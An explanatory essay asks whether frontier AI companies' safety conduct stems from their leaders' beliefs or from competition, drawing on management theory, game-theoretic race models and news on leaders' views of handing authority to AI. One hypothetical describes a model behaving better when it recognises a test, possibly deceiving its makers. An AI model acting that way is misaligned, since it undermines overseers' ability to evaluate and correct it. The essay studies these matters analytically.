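# Do Leaders' Beliefs or Competition Explain How AI Companies Handle Safety?

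## The question and the companies

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Several leaders of these companies have said publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe, even human extinction, yet they continue to build it. A company's safety conduct is what it does about that danger: how much it spends on safety, how it tests its models, when it releases them, what it commits to in writing and which laws it lobbies for.

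There are two competing explanations of how AI companies handle safety. The belief account holds that companies differ largely because their leaders have different beliefs and values. The structural account holds that competition, investors, regulation and imitation largely determine safety conduct, whoever leads. Both have counterparts in management research. Upper echelons theory traces a firm's choices to its top executives, while work on institutional isomorphism describes how organisations in the same field become alike. If the belief account is right, it matters a great deal who runs these companies and who can remove them. If the structural account is right, replacing a chief executive would change little, and anyone who wants safer conduct would do better to work on laws and markets.

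### The companies and who leads them

A frontier AI company builds some of the most capable AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the most discussed test case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, founded it with colleagues from OpenAI and has published several long essays on the risks of AI. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive is Sam Altman and its president is Greg Brockman.

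Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models. Demis Hassabis co-founded it and led it until August 2026. He stepped down during a restructuring that followed model delays and prominent departures, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*, Hassabis has become chair, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, now runs the laboratory and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

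Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Alexandr Wang is its chief AI officer. Elon Musk founded xAI and runs it as part of his rocket company, SpaceX. The Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek (founded by Liang Wenfeng) and Moonshot AI (founded by Yang Zhilin). They are a useful contrast because they work under a different government and different laws.

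### How likely is catastrophe?

Describing executives as "worried" or "unworried" combines three beliefs that can vary independently: how likely catastrophe is, whether humans should stay in charge once AI far surpasses them, and whether building AI oneself reduces or increases the danger.

The nearest thing to a common record of views on the likelihood of catastrophe is a single sentence from May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including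 Microsoft's chief technology officer and the prize-winning AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It also noted that Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI research lead, had not signed. The accompanying announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023), listed executives from Microsoft and Google among the signatories, "but notably not Meta".

The sentence contains no probability, date or promise. People who put the chance of extinction anywhere from 1 to 50 percent could sign it. It separates the three signatories from Meta, at least as of 2023, but it can't be used to rank the three.

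Amodei was more specific in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, though he too gave no number. He rejected two opposite positions on misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. One, which he attributed to LeCun, is that misalignment cannot happen because a trained machine has no source of hostile impulses. The other is that training must eventually produce systems that seek power. He thought this second argument treated a tidy story about incentives as proof, and said that people who do not build AI every day underestimate how often such stories turn out wrong. He called misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening", but neither inevitable nor even probable from first principles, and thought humanity's odds were good if it acted decisively. He also worried about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons,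 governments using it to seize power, and mass unemployment. In a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted, he named AI companies themselves as "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian states.

Meta has since moved closer to the others, at least in what its AI chief, Wang, says. Fortune reported in November 2026 that he was warning that humanity might lose control. Wang's views may not be Zuckerberg's, and he can give a warning without Meta changing what it does. Still, as leaders' public statements about the danger become more alike, those statements can explain less of the difference in how their companies act.

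### Should humans stay in charge?

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity or take over its leading role. It is a value judgement, though people easily mistake it for a forecast. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, drew this distinction in a Harvard lecture in October 2026. He described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will displace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball wants people to reject the consensus. In the essay version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), he added that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

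Resignation of this kind is easy to find. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo quoted an unnamed employee of a large AI laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule over people permanently. He called this "not my preferred outcome" but thought it much better than everyone dying. He is not a successionist, but Teslo also found that many people in San Francisco regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better possible futures, which is closer to successionism.

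Anthropic is at the centre of this argument because of one news report. On 25 November 2026, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) wrote for Axios that a consensus had formed among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also cited a series of remarks by Amodei and a product slide, several years old and made public through litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". In February 2026 Amodei said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, which is a recommendation. His 2024 remark that AI systems would one day lead research projects and give humans orders reads more like a forecast. He had also said that in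 many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei rejected the report the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). A second Axios article, Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reports that he opposes handing government to AI but thinks greater autonomy is clearly desirable in many cases when AI does tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

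The same distinction determines whether the employees' reported view counts as successionism. It does if "authority" means government, but not if it means running hospitals and power grids under human law, and the report does not make clear which is meant. The evidence shows only that some Anthropic staff reportedly favour a handover of some kind, and that their chief executive says he does not favour one that includes government.

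Rival leaders have opposed the reported Anthropic view. Wang wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Musk has predicted that humans will become "like pet Labradors" beside superintelligence, but he backs technology that would link brains to computers so that people can keep an advantage.

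Amodei dismissed his rivals' language as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and said they had changed nothing in their products to match it. The charge is hard to assess from outside, and everyone involved had interests to protect. Anthropic had listed its shares a week earlier, and the price fell below its opening-day level on the day he replied. Mills found that some AI leaders feared talk of a handover was feeding a public backlash against the industry. Public statements about human control are therefore weak evidence of what any of these people believe.

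### Does building it oneself reduce the danger?

Suppose two chief executives both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent. One thinks it would be 12 percent without her company, because less careful rivals would take its place. The other thinks it would be 8 percent without his, because his models push everyone to move faster. She has a reason to carry on and he has a reason to stop, although their estimates of the danger are identical. The choice depends on the difference

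P(catastrophe | we build) − P(catastrophe | we do not build)

and the level of risk does not settle whether that difference is positive or negative. (A leader might also build despite a positive difference, if the expected benefits seemed large enough.)

Amodei thinks the difference is negative for Anthropic. He starts by arguing, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that nobody can stop the technology from being built, because if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he described Anthropic as a middle way between not building AI, which leaves it to those states or forgoes its benefits, and building it recklessly fast.

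That shows at most that abstaining achieves little. The further claim, that a careful company lowers the risk, rests on what Amodei calls the race to the top, in which one company's good practices lead rivals to match them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this works. Rivals can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Good practices also attract staff. When a candidate joins because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice afterwards. He admits that the leading company influences the others most, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

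This belief is very hard to check because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. It is also convenient for someone who runs an AI company, though neither point makes it false.

Altman signed the same sentence in 2023 but gives a different justification. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he wrote with Brockman, says commercial competition drives progress, widens choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Amodei expects the commercial race to make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on keeping AI under control. A leader who sees competition mainly as protection has less reason to hold back a release than one who sees it mainly as a hazard, even if both fear extinction equally. Hinton and Bengio also signed, and neither runs a frontier AI company, but professors have many other reasons not to run one.

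A very frightened leader may race as hard as anyone if they also think a careful company must stay in front to have any influence. So even if leaders' beliefs explain how companies handle safety, the most frightened leader will not necessarily move slowest.

### What each account predicts

The two accounts still give different predictions about the main parts of safety conduct.

| | Belief account | Structural account |
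|---|---|---|
| Spending | Leaders who fear catastrophe fund more safety work, including work that sells nothing, and protect it when money is short | Companies spend similar shares, follow what customers and regulators demand, and cut back when rivals gain ground |
| Release timing | Some companies hold back a risky model after a rival has released a similar one | A rival's launch shortens testing everywhere |
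| Written policies | Texts differ with leaders' worries, and companies keep costly promises | Texts grow alike, and companies loosen promises that put them at a disadvantage |
| Lobbying | Worried leaders support laws that would cost their own company money | Companies resist costly laws, or support those that burden rivals more |

Dave Karpf, who has long studied technology executives' manifestos, made the structural argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He wrote that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money" and that a few lightly regulated companies racing for customers and investors will produce the worst outcomes. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about it. Amodei accepts much of this argument. He has called the money in AI a "trap" that makes restraint very difficult, and he concludes that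 only legislation can solve the problem of careless companies. Lotz noted in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) that when Amodei and Altman called for slower development in autumn 2026, both their companies acknowledged that slowing down weakens a company's competitive position.

Much of the evidence fits both accounts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, observed that Anthropic's safety work has helped it win large business customers, because the same work makes its models more reliable and easier to control. A leader who believed in safety and one who only wanted sales would both have funded it. Leaders might also support laws that bind every company for either reason, since such laws keep a careful company from losing ground to its rivals. Even a leader indifferent to extinction might want them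 if rivals were cutting corners. Similar policies across the industry could mean that competition pushed every company toward the same choices, or that one company's leaders acted on conviction and the rest copied them. Telling these apart requires knowing which company acted first and what it gave up by doing so. Competition may also influence which beliefs leaders hold, because investors and boards may pick leaders whose beliefs already suit the race.

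Voluntary, expensive conduct with no visible commercial return would count against the structural account, especially if it lasted for years. So would lasting differences between companies that face the same customers, investors and laws. The belief account would be weaker if leaders with opposed beliefs behaved alike, or if a leader with strong stated beliefs dropped a commitment as soon as a rival gained ground. A change of leader is a more direct test, because the market stays much the same from one month to the next. Beliefs probably matter if conduct shifts with the new leader, and probably matter less if it doesn't. Google DeepMind's change of leader in August 2026 is a poor test, since Hassabis stayed on as chair and the company reorganised at the same time.

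A mixed view holds that leaders' beliefs matter, but only as far as competition allows. A company with large profits or a long technical lead can act on its leaders' convictions, while one that is short of money cannot. This is plausible but too easy to defend, because a supporter can explain any cautious act by saying the company had freedom to choose and any reckless one by saying it had none. Testing the view requires a measure of that freedom that does not depend on the company's conduct, such as cash reserves or the distance to the nearest competitor. Evidence that leaders' beliefs made as much difference at hard-pressed companies as at comfortable ones would then count against the view.

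## Two theories of why firms act as they do

Management researchers developed the idea of managerial discretion, meaning a leader's freedom of action, to settle a disagreement about how much leaders shape what their firms do. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), first published in 1983, explained why organisations in the same field become so similar. A year later, *Upper Echelons* (Hambrick and Mason, 1984) argued that a firm reflects the people at the top of it. According to *Upper Echelons Theory* (Bekos and Chari, 2026), the prevailing theories at the time held that managers had little influence because firms were so set in their ways and so constrained by their surroundings.

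### How a leader's beliefs become a firm's choices

Upper echelons theory holds that executives rely on their own beliefs and values when they face big decisions, because they cannot calculate a purely rational answer. They have far more information than anyone can take in, and much of it is ambiguous. Bekos and Chari divide what executives rely on into a "cognitive base", which is what they know and assume about the future, and values, which are the principles they use to rank possible outcomes.

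The filtering has three steps. Executives look at only part of what is going on (a limited field of vision), take in only some of what they look at (selective perception), and then decide what it means (interpretation). Suppose safety testers at four companies find that a new model behaves better when it seems to recognise a test. The first chief executive never hears about it because she reads only sales figures and benchmark scores. The second receives a long summary that includes the finding, but skips that page. The other two read it closely, but one thinks the model may be deceiving its makers and the other thinks the behaviour is a bug to fix after launch. The four companies have the same evidence but will probably respond to it differently.

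AI leaders' estimates of the danger belong to the cognitive base, while their views on whether humans should stay in charge are values. Evidence could change those estimates but may do little to change those values.

Hambrick and Mason claimed only that managers' backgrounds "partially" predict what firms do. They wrote about backgrounds because beliefs are hard to measure. Researchers can rarely give chief executives psychological tests, so they use age, education, career history and shareholdings instead. Bekos and Chari concede that these measures leave out how executives actually think. If firms with younger executives take more risks, that could be because young executives like risk, or because boards that want risk hire young executives. AI leaders have published far more about their beliefs than most executives do, but their public statements are also an imperfect measure of what they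 believe.

Hambrick and Mason also expected the whole top team to predict a firm's choices better than its chief executive alone. Later work limited this claim to teams that actually make decisions together. Where executives work separately, it makes more sense to study whoever makes the decision in question. In an AI company, that might be the few people who approve a release.

### When leaders have room to act

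Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein introduced the concept of managerial discretion in 1987 to explain when leaders should matter. Leaders with wide discretion can act on their personal beliefs, so those beliefs should affect what the firm does. A firm whose leader has no discretion will act much the same whoever runs it. One early study found that top teams' characteristics had more influence on strategic change in the computer industry than in natural gas, where executives have less freedom.

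*Managerial Discretion* (Wangrow, Schepker and Barker, 2015) reviews the research that followed. Discretion depends on the industry, the company and the leader. Growing markets, varied products and spare cash increase it, as do a leader's power base within the firm and tolerance for ambiguity. Heavy regulation, powerful competitors or suppliers, large investments in equipment, and a company's size and age reduce it.

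Frontier AI companies have features that pull both ways.

| Source of discretion | What widens it | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | The market is growing fast, and American law leaves many safety decisions to the companies | A few close rivals want the same customers, and a handful of firms supply the chips and computing power |
| Company | OpenAI and Anthropic are young, and both combine profit with a public mission, so their leaders can justify many different choices | Data centres commit huge sums years ahead, and a company that makes losses needs investors to keep paying |
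| Leader | Several founders still run their companies, some with voting control | A leader who thinks rivals will build the technology anyway sees fewer options |

The balance differs from company to company. Meta has a very profitable advertising business, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has voting control, so its conduct should follow his views fairly closely. Google DeepMind is harder to place. Its parent has plenty of money, but Wangrow and colleagues used Google as an example of a firm whose executives probably face bureaucracy, and the laboratory's head reports to Google's chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic are younger and less bound by established routines, but they have depended much more on outside capital.

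Discretion also varies by decision within the same company. Amodei can probably choose what Anthropic's safety researchers study without asking any investor, but he would probably need investors' agreement to skip a generation of models. A leader's beliefs should therefore appear first in choices that put the company at little competitive disadvantage, which are the weakest evidence that beliefs can overcome competition.

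The last entry in the table is a belief that works as a constraint. Wangrow and colleagues describe research on chief executives' "locus of control", meaning how much they think they control events. Those who thought they were in control innovated more and took greater risks, while those who did not were more likely to follow competitors. An AI leader who says that competition leaves no choice may be describing the market correctly. But a different person in the same job might see a choice, in which case part of what looks like a structural constraint comes from the leader's own belief.

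Hambrick (2007), in *Upper echelons theory*, restated the theory and discussed refinements to it, including job demands, or how difficult an executive finds the job. Executives with time to spare can study a problem thoroughly and reach an answer that fits the facts, while those under severe pressure take mental shortcuts and rely on experience and temperament. A close rival takes options away from a chief executive, which should make beliefs matter less overall, but it also leaves less time to think, which should make them matter more in choosing among the options that remain. So even if racing makes AI companies more alike on average, it could make the hurried decisions before a launch depend more on who leads the company.

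Researchers cannot yet measure all of this. Wangrow and colleagues found that few studies had tested whether discretion works as Hambrick and Finkelstein proposed, and that most had measured it by industry. An industry-level measure would give OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta the same score, so it can't explain why they differ.

### Why firms in one field grow alike

The structural account combines two mechanisms that sociologists treat separately. Powell (2023) describes both in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture looking back on the 1983 article. Where competition is fierce and firms' survival depends on measured performance, selection makes firms in the same niche alike. Where competition is weaker, firms can still become alike because they answer to the same authorities, copy each other, or employ people from the same professions, which is called institutional isomorphism. DiMaggio and Powell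 thought that the state and the professions had replaced the market as the main force making firms alike.

Competition for customers puts a firm at a disadvantage if it takes an expensive precaution that customers don't value. But institutional pressure can keep such a precaution in place, or spread it, because a firm without it looks irresponsible. If the structural account is right, safety conduct could therefore become uniformly good or uniformly bad, depending on what the authorities and professions demand.

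DiMaggio and Powell named three kinds of institutional pressure. One of them, coercive pressure, comes from the law and from organisations that a firm depends on. In *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, Harrison (2024) retells their example of WNET, a public television station in New York. The station relied on government money, which the Reagan administration had cut, so it had good reason not to upset its critics in Washington. In AI, a 2025 California law required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, a written policy on which safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. The requirement applied whether or not a developer's chief executive feared that AI could cause human extinction.

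Mimetic pressure leads firms to imitate others when they are uncertain what works, because copying a respected rival takes little effort and is easy to defend. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Imitation probably played a part, but it was not the only pressure. The British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

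Normative pressure comes from shared training and professional standards, which people carry from job to job. Consultants also spread ideas. WNET had many small, autonomous departments until its consultants recommended a more top-down structure, which made it look like any other broadcaster. In AI, researchers often move between the same few companies, and Amodei counts on such hiring to help spread Anthropic's practices.

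DiMaggio and Powell also expected organisations to be more alike in fields where they depend on the same few sources of support and deal often with the state. They expected this similarity to develop faster where organisations have few models to copy, and where the technology is uncertain or the goals are unclear. Frontier AI fits most of this description, so its companies should be converging quickly. But these were hypotheses, and Powell has since listed problems with the theory. He asked what happens when the three pressures conflict, and noted that pressure to conform can produce variety by accident. An AI company might well face conflicting pressures if its safety researchers' professional standards favour delay while its investors want a launch.

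Similarity between firms' policies also does not show why the firms adopted them. *Isomorphism diffusion and decoupling*, a later review of this research, points out that many researchers treated similarity as the reason practices spread, when it is at most a result.

### Policies that change little

A company can also adopt a policy and carry on much as before. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, called this decoupling and explained why sensible people do it. Society expects a respectable organisation to have certain things, such as a safety department, and one that ignores these expectations looks negligent and may lose support. But general rules often fit the work badly, so following them to the letter would be slow and expensive. The easiest solution is to keep the rule on paper and let staff do whatever the job requires. Meyer and Rowan's examples include no-smoking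 signs, which protect a firm from charges of negligence even if nobody enforces them.

Meyer and Rowan described how organisations maintain a gap between their stated policies and what they do. They delegate work to professionals whom managers do not check. They set goals that are vague or that concern activity instead of results, so a hospital promises to treat patients rather than cure them. They avoid collecting data on how well things work and keep inspection to a minimum. This need not be dishonest, since staff often believe in the policy and work hard informally to make things turn out well.

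Meyer and Rowan expected less decoupling where outsiders can easily judge the product. Outsiders can easily judge only some aspects of AI products. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes working code, but cannot tell whether its maker has reduced the chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1. Promises about catastrophic risk are therefore easier to decouple from practice than promises about reliability. A safety framework would be a likely case of decoupling if its key terms were vague and the company alone judged whether it had complied. A company that let outsiders check its work and publish what they found would be doing the opposite of what Meyer and Rowan predicted.

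Decoupling also leaves room for the belief account. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations in the same industry tend to have similar formal structures but may differ greatly in what they do. The same outside pressure could lead two AI companies to publish nearly identical frameworks, yet one might delay a model that fails its tests while the other rewrites the tests. Leaders' beliefs might explain that difference even if they explain nothing about the frameworks themselves. However, Meyer and Rowan supported their argument with examples and did not measure how common decoupling is. It would be unfair to assume that an AI company's policy is empty just because the company had a reason to want one.

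### Who joins which company

Both theories tend to treat a company's members as given, but people choose where they work. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe may look for a job at the company known as the most cautious, and someone who thinks such fears are exaggerated will probably go elsewhere. Investors and founders can sort themselves in the same way, as when Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to start their own company.

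Sorting makes it easy to give a leader too much credit. Suppose a company with a worried chief executive spends twice as large a share of its budget on safety as a rival with an unworried one. If most of the company's staff are worried too, they may have proposed the safety projects and might resign if anyone cancelled them, so a less worried successor would find the spending hard to cut. The apparent effect of the leader would then be an effect of the whole workforce, although the leader may have attracted those people in the first place.

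A change of chief executive is also harder to interpret if people tend to join companies whose beliefs they share. When a company's conduct stays the same under a successor with different beliefs, the cause may be competition and regulation, or it may be the workforce. If it is the workforce, the conduct should last only until enough of the staff have left. Comparing companies helps separate these explanations. Sorting should produce differences between companies that persist after a change of leader, while the structural account predicts that companies under the same pressures will differ little in the first place.

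Sorting also affects who enters the industry. People who think building frontier AI is indefensible mostly don't found companies to do it, and some leaders who come to think so leave. The remaining leaders all decided that building was acceptable. A comparison among them leaves out the people whose beliefs would have made the biggest difference, so beliefs could appear to matter little even if they strongly affect who builds at all.

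### Where the theories conflict and where they fit together

The two theories conflict most clearly over the effect of uncertainty. Nobody knows how to make a highly capable AI system safe, or how safe is safe enough. In upper echelons theory, this uncertainty gives leaders more influence because they have to use their own judgement where the facts don't settle the question, whereas in DiMaggio and Powell's theory it makes firms copy each other faster. These can't both be the main effect at the same company at the same time.

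Leaders' beliefs could matter first and copying later. When a problem is new, companies have nobody to copy, so a leader with strong convictions may try something while others wait. Once an example exists, copying it is easier than inventing an alternative. If so, companies would differ most in the early years and grow more alike later. They would also differ more over new problems than over old ones, even with the same people in charge.

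A founder can start a practice out of belief, and other firms can adopt it without sharing that belief. Meyer and Rowan wrote that powerful organisations try to turn their own procedures into rules for everyone. They gave the example of carmakers, which tried to influence public opinion about what makes a good car and the legal standards for an adequate one. Powell's later list of missing mechanisms included "proselytizing", or championing a practice in public. Amodei's "race to the top" is a plan of this kind. If it succeeds, a practice that began with a leader's beliefs will have spread to every company through imitation and law. A later survey would show no differences between the companies, and its readers might wrongly conclude that leaders never mattered.

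The plan depends on rivals copying the first company's practices as well as its written framework. The framework is public, so a rival can imitate its wording in weeks. The testing behind it requires staff and computing power and sometimes delays a launch, and outsiders see much less of it. Companies under competitive pressure therefore have a strong incentive to copy the document and do less of the testing.

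## Mathematical models of a race between developers

The pressure that competition puts on a company to test less depends on how close its rivals are, what winning is worth and how much the company minds losing. Researchers have built mathematical models that vary these quantities one at a time. The models help show what has to be true for competition to override a leader's values. They are not evidence of what real companies do, because the companies in them are imaginary.

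### One prize, and safety that costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins. That AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

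Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster. A company can have a high e without hating its rivals, for example because it would go bankrupt if it came second or because its leaders expect the winner to abuse its power.

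Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the front-runner is ahead by D. If the front-runner chooses safety s, the follower can win only by going below s − D. Its AI would then be safe with a probability just under s − D, which is also what winning would be worth to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore gains by undercutting if

s − D > (1 − e)s, or s > D/e.

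A front-runner that wants to stay in front can choose a safety level of at most min(1, D/e), which matches the paper's result. The maximum safety levels for a lead of 0.3 are below.

| Enmity | Highest safety the front-runner can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, if the front-runner chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower could win with just under 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it would get from losing. At 0.6, the follower gets 0.3 whether it wins or loses, so it has no reason to undercut.

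### Whose values set the safety level

Armstrong and colleagues gave all teams the same enmity, but noted in a footnote that it could differ. If it does, the e in D/e is the follower's enmity, because the follower decides whether to undercut the front-runner on safety. The front-runner's own enmity doesn't affect the result. Suppose the company in second place regards losing as no better than disaster. A cautious chief executive in the lead would then choose a safety level of only 0.3, even if she would be almost as happy for a rival to build safe AI as to build it herself, and a much more ruthless person in her position would choose the same level.

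This supports the structural account for the front-runner, but her choices are constrained partly by what another company's leaders value. Replacing her would change nothing, but replacing the follower's chief executive with someone less hostile could double the safety level at the front-runner's company. Similarly, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, a laggard that is only moderately adversarial does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

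*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural evidence that followers matter. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. They responded to the opponent's earlier choices, and those who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Attitudes to risk alone could not explain this. However, the game was simplified, and its players had much less at stake than people running companies.

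The front-runner's values do matter if she is willing to lose. Suppose she commits to full safety while leading by 0.3. A follower with an enmity of 1 will then win with a safety level just under 0.7, which is much better for the world than 0.3. The front-runner will prefer this outcome if 0.7(1 − e) is greater than 0.3, where e is now her own enmity, so e must be below about 0.57. Her commitment has to be binding, because otherwise she can retake the lead with a safety level just under 1 once the follower has settled at 0.7, and the undercutting starts again.

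### Fear of disaster can speed up the race

A leader who thinks only her own company can be trusted will not want to lose, and Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, worked out how such a belief affects a race. Two players are close to deploying an extremely powerful AI. The one that deploys first pays a cost I and, if the AI is safe, takes the whole prize V. If the AI is unsafe, both suffer a loss R. With p as the probability that it is safe, the payoffs are

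deploying first: pV − (1 − p)R − I

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − p)R.

The loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. For example, let the prize be 100, the cost 10, the loss 1,000 and the probability of safety 0.8. Deploying first is worth −130 and waiting is worth −200, so deploying is better by 70 even though its expected value is negative. The difference is still 70 if the loss is 10,000.

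Now suppose the player believes that its rival's AI has only a 0.7 probability of being safe. Waiting is then worth −300, and the advantage of deploying first rises to 170. Tan calls the extra 100 a "saviour premium". It equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the believed difference between the two AIs' probabilities of being safe, so it would be 1,000 if the loss were 10,000. The leaders who most fear catastrophe and most distrust their rivals therefore have the strongest reason to hurry, even if they are wrong that their own AI would be safer. Tan cites Amodei, Altman and Musk as people who justify racing in this way.

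The cancellation depends on the rival deploying immediately if the first player waits. If both waited, neither would suffer the loss, and they would have time to make the AI safer. Tan argues that this option is no longer available once a race is under way, but also discusses Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model of the choice before a race begins. In that model, cooperation can last if the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. So a leader who fears misaligned AI could slow down if they expect rivals to show restraint, but speed up if they don't.

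### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
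| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, since the front-runner is likely to have a closer rival. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With μ = 10, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent.

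Later models mostly give similar results for the effect of the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value.

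Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows a rival is right behind it will cut its precautions, whereas one that knows nothing has to choose a level that suits the average case. In their model, however, telling all teams each other's capabilities can be safer than telling each team only its own, if enmity and μ are both low. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that information about rivals has two opposing effects, one of which is that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability.

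When a laboratory warns others about a dangerous capability, it may also reveal its progress to rivals, because it can give the warning only after seeing evidence of the capability. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, showed that rivals may respond by investing sooner, and that advanced laboratories therefore withhold warnings more often. Paying laboratories to report produces more warnings, but also makes each one more likely to speed up a rival. A confidential channel for warnings can reduce this problem. If Ding is right, a company's silence about a danger is poor evidence that its leaders don't care about the danger.

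### When developers can cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, treated safety as a choice between cooperating, which means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, and defecting. Let p be the probability that a company gives to its rival cooperating. The company should cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

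where a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. Cooperation becomes more attractive as p, a or b rises and as c or d falls. Askell and colleagues call these five conditions high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside.

For example, if a = 10, b = 2, c = 8 and d = 4, the company should cooperate when it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If an agreement reduced the disadvantage of being the only careful company, raising b to 3, the threshold would fall to 33 percent. But if the payoff for defecting alone were 12, the company should defect however much it trusted its rival, and only a change in the payoffs could make cooperation the better choice. A leader's beliefs about rivals can therefore determine the company's choice in some markets and have no effect in others.

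Askell and colleagues expected cooperation to be easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because each has a reputation to protect and can retaliate. They cited OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to start helping it. In the 2013 model's terms, OpenAI was promising low enmity. If the front-runner believed such a promise from a follower, it could be more careful.

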